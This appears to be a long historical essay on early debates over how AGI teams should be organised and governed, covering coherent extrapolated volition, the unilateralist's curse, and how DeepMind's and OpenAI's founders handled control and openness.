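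Some readers asked whether he could be making another such mistake. One reader, Cormac, asked how much these failures had lowered his confidence in his current ideas, and said he still wrote like a man who had never admitted a failure. Lara Foster asked how he would know it was safe to go ahead. If he planned to have experts check his work, she asked, who could they be, given how highly he rated his own intelligence, and how would he know they weren't yes-men?

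Legg worried instead that a small group solving a harder version of the problem would almost certainly finish after someone else. He answered Yudkowsky in his own language: "if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the same." Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it. Shulman agreed that a team can sometimes be right to cut its precautions because a more reckless rival is close behind. But the argument suits anyone who already wants to go ahead, and he warned that people use it in a biased way.

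Yudkowsky did not always meet his own standard. A reply in *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, apparently by him, bases the estimate "most fundamentally" on the fact that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work. That is a good reason to think the work worth doing but a poor reason to expect success, because a lack of other researchers does not make the problem easier.

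### Coherent extrapolated volition

A team that solved every technical problem would still have to give its machine a goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to do this without imposing the programmers' wishes on everyone else.

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

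A person may be missing more than facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, when his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would reject it if he were more like the person he wants to be.

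The machine would make this kind of prediction, or "extrapolation", for all of humanity, estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, came closer to their own ideals and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted wishes weighed by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

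He intended this method only as a starting point. The machine would first work out what people would want to replace the method with, which might be an improved version of it, a constitution or no AI at all. This gave the programmers some room for error, because humanity could replace a method that was merely adequate. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement probably didn't belong in the starting method, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

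Yudkowsky thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. To explain why programmers shouldn't write their own morality into the machine, he imagined a team from al-Qaeda who sincerely feared making a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless. The best advice they might accept would be to distrust their present opinions, ask what they would think if they knew more, and ask the same about everyone else. They would want him to follow the same advice, so he thought he should. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

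This is a good argument against a team that trusts its own moral opinions too much. It wouldn't stop a corrupt team from describing the proposal in public and building something else, or protect anyone from a technical mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that he was describing what he wanted the machine to do, and that he did not yet know how to build it.

### What the team would still choose

Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would have to turn phrases such as "knew more" into mathematics. He acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different futures, and that people might never get from one to another. He was willing to accept this if all the futures were good.

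Somebody would also have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky proposed starting with every living human and letting them decide whether to include chimpanzees. But he feared that a machine that extrapolated each infant's wishes separately might never let the infant become a normal human being, since infants don't wish to grow up. Partly for this reason, he preferred to combine everybody's wishes at the start. He argued that humanity could later choose to give each person separate control, whereas nobody could undo the opposite choice.

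A reader called Christian Rovner disliked the idea that a majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky agreed that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He could have forbidden this in advance, but he thought any such rule would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

LessWrong readers later argued about whether the AI should extrapolate everyone's wishes. One thought it safer to extrapolate only the wishes of the team that built the AI, because its members would care about other people and the machine would therefore treat them well. Another replied that if both methods gave much the same result, neither could be much safer, and that if the results differed, everyone outside the team would have only as much protection as the team wished to give them.

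The second reader also noticed that someone must decide how much agreement is enough before the machine first runs. If nearly everyone must agree, a few people who think death is good for us could stop the machine from curing old age. If the threshold is too low, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the rest.

Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the team had made these choices fairly. They couldn't check the machine's conclusions against what people want now, because the two are supposed to differ. A team could sincerely tell hostile members of the public that they would agree if they knew more. Yudkowsky saw this danger in ordinary politics, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's true wishes while that person protests. He thought a superintelligence could extrapolate people's wishes much more reliably than a politician, but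 people would first have to trust the team that programmed it.

Yudkowsky also discouraged arguments about what the machine would decide. Members of the SL4 list who wanted to have them had to give money to the institute first, starting at $10 for 48 hours. A pass that lasted until the Singularity cost $1,000. He was afraid that people would enjoy these arguments too much to do any useful work. Anyone could still point out a problem without paying, but he decided what counted as a problem, and he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation as one.

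### The last judge and the donors' veto

Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge" to check the result before they gave up control. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would see the future that the machine predicted and either approve or reject it. The judge could not ask for changes, because that would give one person control over the future.

After a refusal the programmers could try another method, such as extrapolating an idealised human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, because a team that kept trying until it liked the answer would in effect be choosing the answer. One bit of influence is a single choice between yes and no. Picking one of three outcomes gives a team at most 1.6 bits, compared with four bits for picking one of sixteen.

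A judge might easily be wrong. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. A good future might shock a judge from our time as badly. Yudkowsky had not decided whether the plan needed a judge, and he expected a better theory of Friendly AI to settle the question.

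Around 2010, a LessWrong comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, described a second check. He was inclined to give the institute's donors a veto over the whole process, weighted by the share of income each had given. The machine would extrapolate the donors' wishes to work out whether they would refuse, rather than have them actually vote.

This gave donors a power that nobody else would have, although Yudkowsky had wanted everyone's vote to count equally. It was also a curious change from 2000, when he had feared that donors on the board would lose their nerve and stop the launch. The larger problem is that the machine would calculate the veto in much the same way as everything else, so if the team had misunderstood how to extrapolate a person's wishes, the veto would probably be wrong too. A living judge can also misunderstand the future, but his opinion doesn't depend on the program.

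Another reader was uneasy because the institute seemed to plan to perfect a system and then impose it, without listening to the people it was meant to help. Yudkowsky expected the machine to learn almost everything useful from watching people and predicting what they would say. He compared the reader's unease to that of people who feel safer driving than flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. But passengers have good reason to trust an airliner, because other people have already flown millions of miles in similar ones and investigators have studied the crashes.

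### Five friends or a hundred strangers

People who defended a small team often said it could keep a secret. But one LessWrong reader asked whether anyone would rather trust five people, who were probably friends, or a hundred strangers working for fame and money. The reader argued that the five might do anything, whatever they had promised, while the hundred would be much harder to control and would supervise and compete with one another.

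A team of a hundred is safer than a small one only if its members can see enough of the work to object to it. A company can employ a hundred people, show each of them one small part of the work and leave every important decision to five friends. Extra members help most when they don't owe their jobs or friendships to the people they are supposed to watch.

Other readers argued about whether private assurances were enough. One had been told privately that the institute would go to great lengths to avoid doing anything nasty. He believed this, and thought that sincere private assurances were the best anyone could hope for. Another replied that such assurances were "usually worth diddly-squat" compared with publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone use it. If the managers of an open project turn against its users, the users can take the code and carry on without them.

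Outsiders can't tell whether a promise has been broken if they don't know what it was. Published code would be better evidence, but another reader thought that publishing the code of a nearly finished AGI would be disastrous, because many groups instead of one would then decide whether it was safe to launch, and the hastiest would launch first. He preferred to let trustworthy outsiders study the code in a controlled place without taking a copy away. This seems the best idea in the exchange, but it leaves Foster's question about yes-men unanswered unless somebody outside the team chooses the reviewers.

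### Dai's question

Many people at the institute answered these doubts with a more modest plan. They did not yet know whether a Friendly AI was possible, so they wanted a team to study the question before deciding whether to go ahead. Dai (2012), in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, objected that even the study would be dangerous if the team's members weren't rational enough to accept a disappointing answer.

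Team members might overrate their abilities and therefore the plan's chances. They might not want years of work on the theory to go to waste. They might also become attached to being Friendly AI researchers, a position they would lose if they concluded that nobody should build a Friendly AI. If most of the team did decide to stop, someone who disagreed could leave and start another project using the dangerous knowledge.

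People usually favor an answer that their work and reputation depend on, and the team's members could do the same without being corrupt or even especially vain.

One reader saw a conflict between recruiting people who understood Friendly AI deeply and recruiting people who wouldn't become attached to working on it. The reader suggested giving the study to one team and the construction to another. Dai agreed that the people doing the study would then have no reason to protect their careers as Friendly AI researchers, since those would end whatever they concluded. He saw no other way in which a separate team would be saner, and he thought there were probably better uses for the money. Someone else pointed out that a researcher's worst lapses may matter more than their average rationality. A researcher who is perfectly rational 99 per cent of the time but occasionally flies into a rage may be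 more dangerous than a steady colleague who is slightly less rational.

Several readers preferred to rely on how the team was organised. One mentioned a group writing software for NASA whose testers had a half-hostile relationship with its programmers. Another proposed two teams, one trying to prove that a design could work and the other that it couldn't, perhaps swapping roles partway through. A reply, probably Dai's, described how cryptographers choose a standard. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in. He thought this would suit Friendly AI very well if the builders had enough people and money, which he doubted.

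In 2013 Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was still years away from recruiting such a team and that he hoped the answer would become clearer with time. He asked whether the question affected anything the institute was doing now. Dai said it did, because every reasonable suggestion so far would at least double the resources the project needed and slow it down, while people who didn't care about safety carried on at their usual speed. He took this as a reason to doubt that working on Friendly AI was a good idea at all. Muehlhauser was less troubled, because he had always expected the work to need enormous resources. He thought an AI with three times as much safety work behind it would be better than one with less, whoever built it.

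### The unilateralist's curse

Dai's dissenter, who leaves because everyone else has decided to stop, is an example of a more general problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered what happens when several people, all acting for the common good, can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates how much good the action would do on balance, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group. The more people there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

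Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, added the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who had noticed this may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, confided in his colleagues, and so started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat.

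If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that ten groups could each launch an AI that would do great harm, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a launch would be less than 0.02 per cent. Requiring agreement makes the risk more than four thousand times smaller, even if no group becomes wiser or more honest.

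These figures hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same textbook and believe the same false proof, they may all be wrong together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten groups accept the same mistake, and that they otherwise err independently, with each group's total chance of error still 10 per cent.

| How the groups' errors are related | Any one can launch | Six must agree |
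|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| 5% chance of an error that all ten share | 45% | 5% |
| All ten always judge alike | 10% | 10% |

Groups that think alike produce fewer stray launches, but a vote among them gives much less protection. If they always agree, ten groups are no better than one. A small team of friends who learned the subject from the same person is probably near the bottom of the table, and adding more like them would hardly help.

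Software engineers have faced this problem. One of the readers who answered Dai quoted a 1997 paper by Hatton about systems that run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote. An experiment had shown that programmers who work separately still tend to make some of the same mistakes, but Hatton concluded that several versions were significantly more reliable than one very good version. Partly independent reviewers are therefore worth having, though a team shouldn't multiply their error rates together, because their errors aren't fully independent.

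Groups can also reduce the danger without holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that before acting, each group should ask whether the action would still look good if all the others had judged it bad, since its own decision makes a difference only in that case. In their example, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54. With four, each should wait for about 1, which is as large as the typical error in an estimate. They also suggest letting one person decide for everyone, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily, for example for being the tallest. The tallest person is no more likely to be wrong than anyone else, and a single decision leaves one chance of a mistake instead of several.

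A rule that lets anyone refuse causes the opposite problem. If the AI is safe, and each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it. If only six of the ten had to agree to launch, the safe AI would get through more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone who believes that a bad launch can never be undone may still prefer to give all ten a veto, because people can reconsider a refusal, though this reason is weaker if a careless rival is about to launch.

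*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Its examples are Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to make doctors wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have done more harm than good if everyone had followed it throughout history. Their 2013 version admits that the advice might have required Galileo to obey the Church. A commenter on the post explained some of these cases by pointing out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Most of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that the public was better off not knowing.

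If four members of a closed AI team have reputations or money at stake and the fifth wants to warn outsiders, the fifth has little reason to defer to the majority. The fifth has more reason to defer about launching an AI, because a bad launch does much more damage than a false alarm. One commenter suggested that people should think independently and act together, which would let the fifth member warn outsiders but not launch anything alone.

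In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thought that society usually copes quite well with lone optimists. A chemist can safely propose a doubtful new drug because later trials are meant to catch dangerous ones. He expected the curse to matter most where there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new. He thought future AI met all three conditions. A rule that six groups out of ten must agree is also little use unless somebody can stop the other four. In 2013, when Bostrom and colleagues first described the curse, nobody had the job of stopping an AI team that wanted to go ahead.

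## What did the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI take from the debate?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew some of the people in this debate and had read others, but the evidence that the debate influenced what they did is uneven. Some links are documented, meaning a participant recorded them at the time. Others are reported, meaning they depend on a later memory or someone else's account. A few can only be inferred from a resemblance between the founders' actions and ideas in the debate.

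### Legg and DeepMind's first investors

Legg is the best-documented link between the debate and DeepMind. He had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and had argued with Yudkowsky in public since 2006. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer whom he had met at a neuroscience institute in London. The next year he told an interviewer on LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that a careful team would die along with everyone else if a rival finished first. He may have started DeepMind for that reason, but this is an inference.

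Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Institute's Summit in 2010. Thiel sponsored the Summit, and Hassabis met him through it, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography and a documentary about Hassabis. Thiel's side got nearly half of DeepMind for $2.3 million. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

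DeepMind gained access to money through the institute's circle, but Thiel may have had other reasons for investing. Huxiu describes him as liking unpopular bets and not much believing in AGI. He hesitated when AI became fashionable after 2012 and DeepMind needed more money.

Tallinn took the risks of AGI seriously. LittleSis, a public database of business connections, lists him among DeepMind's owners, along with Thiel, Elon Musk and the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures. He was also giving money to the institute, so he was funding both warnings about AGI and an attempt to build it.

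Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, met Hassabis through Thiel and invested $5 million. According to Huxiu, he wanted such an important technology to be in responsible hands. DeepMind soon needed far more money than this circle could supply. It raised $25 million in 2013, including $13.6 million from the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

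Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Published figures for the price range from just over $400 million to $650 million. Google also promised to set up an ethics and safety board. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Tallinn said that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table" financially, and that he thought DeepMind chose it partly because of the board. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

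A board of this kind could have given outsiders some say over what DeepMind built, but Google and DeepMind never published its membership, its minutes or any decision it made. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX with Hassabis, Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk left convinced the board was worthless. Musk later had a rival laboratory to justify, so his side's version should be treated with caution. Still, if Isaacson has the guests right, most of them owned, ran or had invested in the project they were supposed to oversee. By December 2015, Musk and Hoffman were both funding OpenAI.

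DeepMind had a second board, this one public, for its work with British hospitals. It first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year, but it ended after Google took over the health team. DeepMind could evidently run a public review board when it wanted to, at least for a hospital app.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, as Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 and later in her book *Supremacy*. One idea was to adopt a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because the founders thought that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. They told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. Google ended the talks in 2021, and Hassabis announced that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

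DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power by then because they had sold the company to Google seven years earlier and depended on its computers. A promise of independence meant less when they could not leave and take the work with them.

DeepMind has since moved further into Google. Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). One of them called it a "small step" in a continuing trend.

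### Did Hassabis plan to finish in seclusion?

Hassabis may have taken up the closed-team plan, but the accounts closest to him are less definite about this than some people have been. Those people have said that he imagined completing AGI in a secluded project, with the best scientists gathered away from the world.

According to a retelling in Huxiu, Demis Hassabis won Musk over by describing DeepMind as a Manhattan Project and himself as its Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the secret laboratory at Los Alamos. But the comparison could refer to the urgency of the work or the quality of the scientists rather than to secrecy. Sam Altman also used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in 2015, for a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world.

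Hassabis dreamed of an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to oversee the last steps to AGI, according to *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, The Wire's review of Sebastian Mallaby's Hassabis biography, *The Infinity Machine*. CERN belongs to many governments and publishes its results, so such a body would be nearly the opposite of a secret team. Olson's reporting on the independence talks is about who would control AGI, and doesn't establish where anyone meant to build it.

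Mallaby spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby's book is therefore good evidence of what Hassabis remembers hoping for, but weaker evidence of what he planned in 2010. His wish for a concentrated final effort is reported, but it is a guess that he took the idea from Yudkowsky. Comparisons to the Manhattan Project were common enough that he could have got it elsewhere.

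### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

The founders of OpenAI encountered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they set up their laboratory. In the book, Bostrom distinguished between how many people build a machine and how many have a say in its purpose. In principle, he wrote, all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. He favoured broad collaboration because teams that expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry and can exchange ideas about safety. He proposed a "common good principle", which begins, "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity". A company could adopt it early and cheaply by promising to give away any annual profit above a very large sum, such as a trillion dollars.

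None of this requires anyone to publish code. Bostrom even preferred, for the time being, forms of collaboration that would not speed up AI.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), praised it on his blog in February 2015. In a March post on regulation, he thanked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. All three had spent years arguing over the institute's plans, so this is a closer link to the debate than most. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

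Many of these people had already gathered in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped found, invited AI researchers to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders were there. The organisers kept the press out and asked participants not to share one another's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what anyone said about secret teams.

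In an open letter afterwards, the participants called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, but took no position on secrecy. Musk gave $10 million for this research, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 teams. These grants were a step towards the large, varied community of researchers that Karnofsky had asked for in 2013.

### Altman's Manhattan Project

The founders' emails show what they planned in private. OpenAI published some of them, and others became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order.

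On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He gave no argument in the email for the premise that somebody would build AI anyway, which Yudkowsky's case for building a superintelligence had also needed.

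In June Altman proposed to start with seven to ten people. A separate group of five would govern the project, made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world" and decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of the five. The researchers' financial reward would come from shares in YC's start-ups and would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

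Altman proposed the kind of board Yudkowsky had feared in 2000, one made up of rich sponsors with power over the engineers. Altman may have been right to distrust the engineers' judgement, but his plan gave the public no more say than Yudkowsky's had.

By November the plan had changed, and the board would consist of Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher from Google, plus two outsiders elected by the board. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk thought the planned figure of $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors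 didn't.

### The public case for openness

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, during the year's main machine-learning conference, in Montreal. The founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, which is close to Bostrom's principle. Musk and Altman had both read his book, so they may well have borrowed the idea, but their emails from 2015 don't mention him.

Copies of OpenAI's launch statement differ on whether AI should be distributed "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the launch. In that copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the copy on OpenAI's website in 2026, the phrase ends with "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The shorter wording may be nearly as old as the other, because a critic quoted it six days after the launch.

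Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and one favoring a few, and that many was probably good. Altman told Levy he wanted AI to be freely available to everyone rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether this would help someone like Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He thought the greater danger was that a single dominant AI would go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it.

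What the founders said about publication depended a good deal on whom they were addressing.

| Date | Audience | Position on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Musk | Altman expects an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release as open source |
| 20 November 2015 | Musk | Altman plans bylaws that require the board's consent before OpenAI releases technology that might endanger humanity |
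| 11 December 2015 | The public | OpenAI will strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and will share any patents |
| 11 December 2015 | Levy's readers | Altman says that anything the group develops will be available to everyone |
| 2 January 2016 | Musk, Altman and Brockman | Sutskever expects OpenAI to become less open as it gets closer to building AI |
| 21 March 2016 | *Wired*'s fact-checker | Brockman drafts an answer saying that OpenAI gives its research away for now but might hold back something dangerous |

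Altman made his promise to Levy knowing that OpenAI might not share everything. Three weeks before the launch, he had told Musk that the board should be able to block a release. He may have been speaking loosely in the interview, and the written statement was more careful, but a volunteer or donor who read only the interview would have misunderstood the plan.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had written for LessWrong, attacked the plan six days after the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) opens with a fable set in the 1920s. The world's elites worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anybody can make from Ford Model T parts. If the builder makes a small mistake, the bomb destroys half the planet. The elites post the instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead.

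Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about, since having a controllable superintelligence at all would be better luck than anyone could expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he has less to do. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

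He expected the last stretch of AI progress to be fast. He put a cow at 90 on a rough scale of how much evolutionary work an intelligence takes, a chimpanzee at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and a modern human at 100, so almost every difference that matters in practice falls within the last point. He also thought it had taken all of history to build a vehicle as fast as a running human, and only four more years to double that speed. If AI went from the level of a cow to superhuman in a month, there would be no time for everyone to get their own.

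He credited the fear of a hard takeoff to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and he shared their doubt that people could correct a superhuman AI afterwards. He argued that if AI improved slowly and stayed under control, openness would prevent a monopoly, but governments and competitors had already coped with Microsoft's monopoly. If it improved so quickly that its owner could defeat the American army, he thought nobody should give away the design. He considered even a world run by Google's Larry Page a much smaller disaster than extinction.

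The argument against publishing is strong if he was right about the takeoff. But he worried too little about monopoly. A government that could break up Microsoft might not be able to break up a company whose machines can outthink government officials, even if the company took ten years to reach that point. He also didn't explain how Dr. Good could win. He had heard that several careless teams were already speeding up, and he suspected that people who knew the danger had started OpenAI out of desperation.

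### Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name does not appear in the published copy of the message sent Musk a link to the essay. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

Sutskever summarised the essay as a worry that someone "unscrupulous" with a huge amount of hardware would use OpenAI's code to build an unsafe AI. This was slightly off, because Alexander worried more about carelessness than bad intentions. But Sutskever accepted the main point, that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly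 the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

This is the best-documented case of an argument from the debate reaching the people who ran a laboratory, and of one of them agreeing with it in writing. The essay may not have changed his mind, since Altman had proposed limits on release before Alexander wrote it.

Sutskever's definition also allowed a company to call itself open while keeping its code, research, model weights and control to itself, as long as it meant to share the benefits later. The public would have to take that intention on trust. Nesov and Bostrom had both considered projects that begin in the open and close later. Sutskever may have reached the idea by himself, and he was franker than either of them about why a laboratory would want to start in the open.

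Altman later credited the debate with more influence than is evident in the emails. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman was writing more than seven years after that decision, so the link rests on his recollection.

### Hibbard and Krakovna reply

Hibbard (2016) publicly answered Alexander that March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the first human-level AI would need computers that only a few institutions could afford, and that the winner of the race would already be using them efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. He still thought that a machine would need time to learn from the world. He also argued that a secret project of that size would be hard to hide, and that governments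 could find and stop it if the public demanded it.

He also argued from the structure of brains. Mammal brains can differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand, yet their neurons stay about 2.6 steps apart in the network. Keeping that distance constant in a larger brain requires more connections per neuron, so adding neurons gets steadily harder. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an AI need not be wired like a mammal's brain.

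Hibbard agreed with OpenAI about openness but disagreed with its main reason for it, that many AIs of roughly equal power would keep one another in check. He expected the first few AIs to earn money that would buy them more intelligence, which would earn them more money, so that latecomers would never catch up. He wanted transparency so that the public could watch those few. He most feared that they would learn to steer people's opinions in ordinary conversation, as advertisers were already trying to do online. He also thought AI was complicated enough for companies to capture their regulators, which was a fair answer to Alexander's faith in government.

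He asked how anybody would know that Dr. Good was really good. He gave the example of Volkswagen, whose secret software did something different from what the company said it did.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a compromise in *Clopen AI* (2016). She judged papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. In her view, releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, but releasing none would also be a mistake. She suggested that developers publish the part of the program that defines the goal and withhold the part that pursues it. Outsiders could then check whether the goal represented society's values without being able to run the system.

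This neatly allows scrutiny without proliferation, and it would have suited the hand-written AIs Yudkowsky once had in mind. It works less well for a system that learns, because the system may end up pursuing a different goal from the one its programmers wrote down.

### Did a second laboratory help?

The founders of OpenAI feared that Google would build the first AGI and that one man would control it. In February 2016 Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. Hassabis's hope for an international body suggests a different philosophy from the one Musk described. But in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they too worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

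Sutskever and Brockman said so in a letter objecting to Musk's own terms. By then the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk had insisted on having unequivocal control at the start. He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew to sixteen members. Sutskever and Brockman answered that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, whatever he now intended. He had said he didn't want such control, but they wrote that he had shown during the negotiation how much it mattered to him. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, since his reasons kept changing.

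Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Yudkowsky had relied on the same safeguard in 2000, when he imagined engineers leaving with their code. Sutskever and Brockman rejected it in a letter to Musk, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

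A second laboratory could prevent Google from having a monopoly, but it left open the question of who controls a laboratory. Its founders faced that question in their own company within two years.

Critics also thought OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible close competitor gives DeepMind a reason to rush, and that publishing results helps create more competitors, some of whom may care less about safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first point, since a smaller lead raises the risk unless hostility between the teams falls enough to offset it, and Musk's emails don't suggest that hostility fell.

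The rivalry was immediate. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and he suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

But OpenAI didn't start the competition for AI researchers. Brockman's notes from February 2016 mention a researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and another whom Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million. Google already had far more staff and computers than anyone else. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have had more time for safety work, or it might have come under the same pressure from Facebook a little later.

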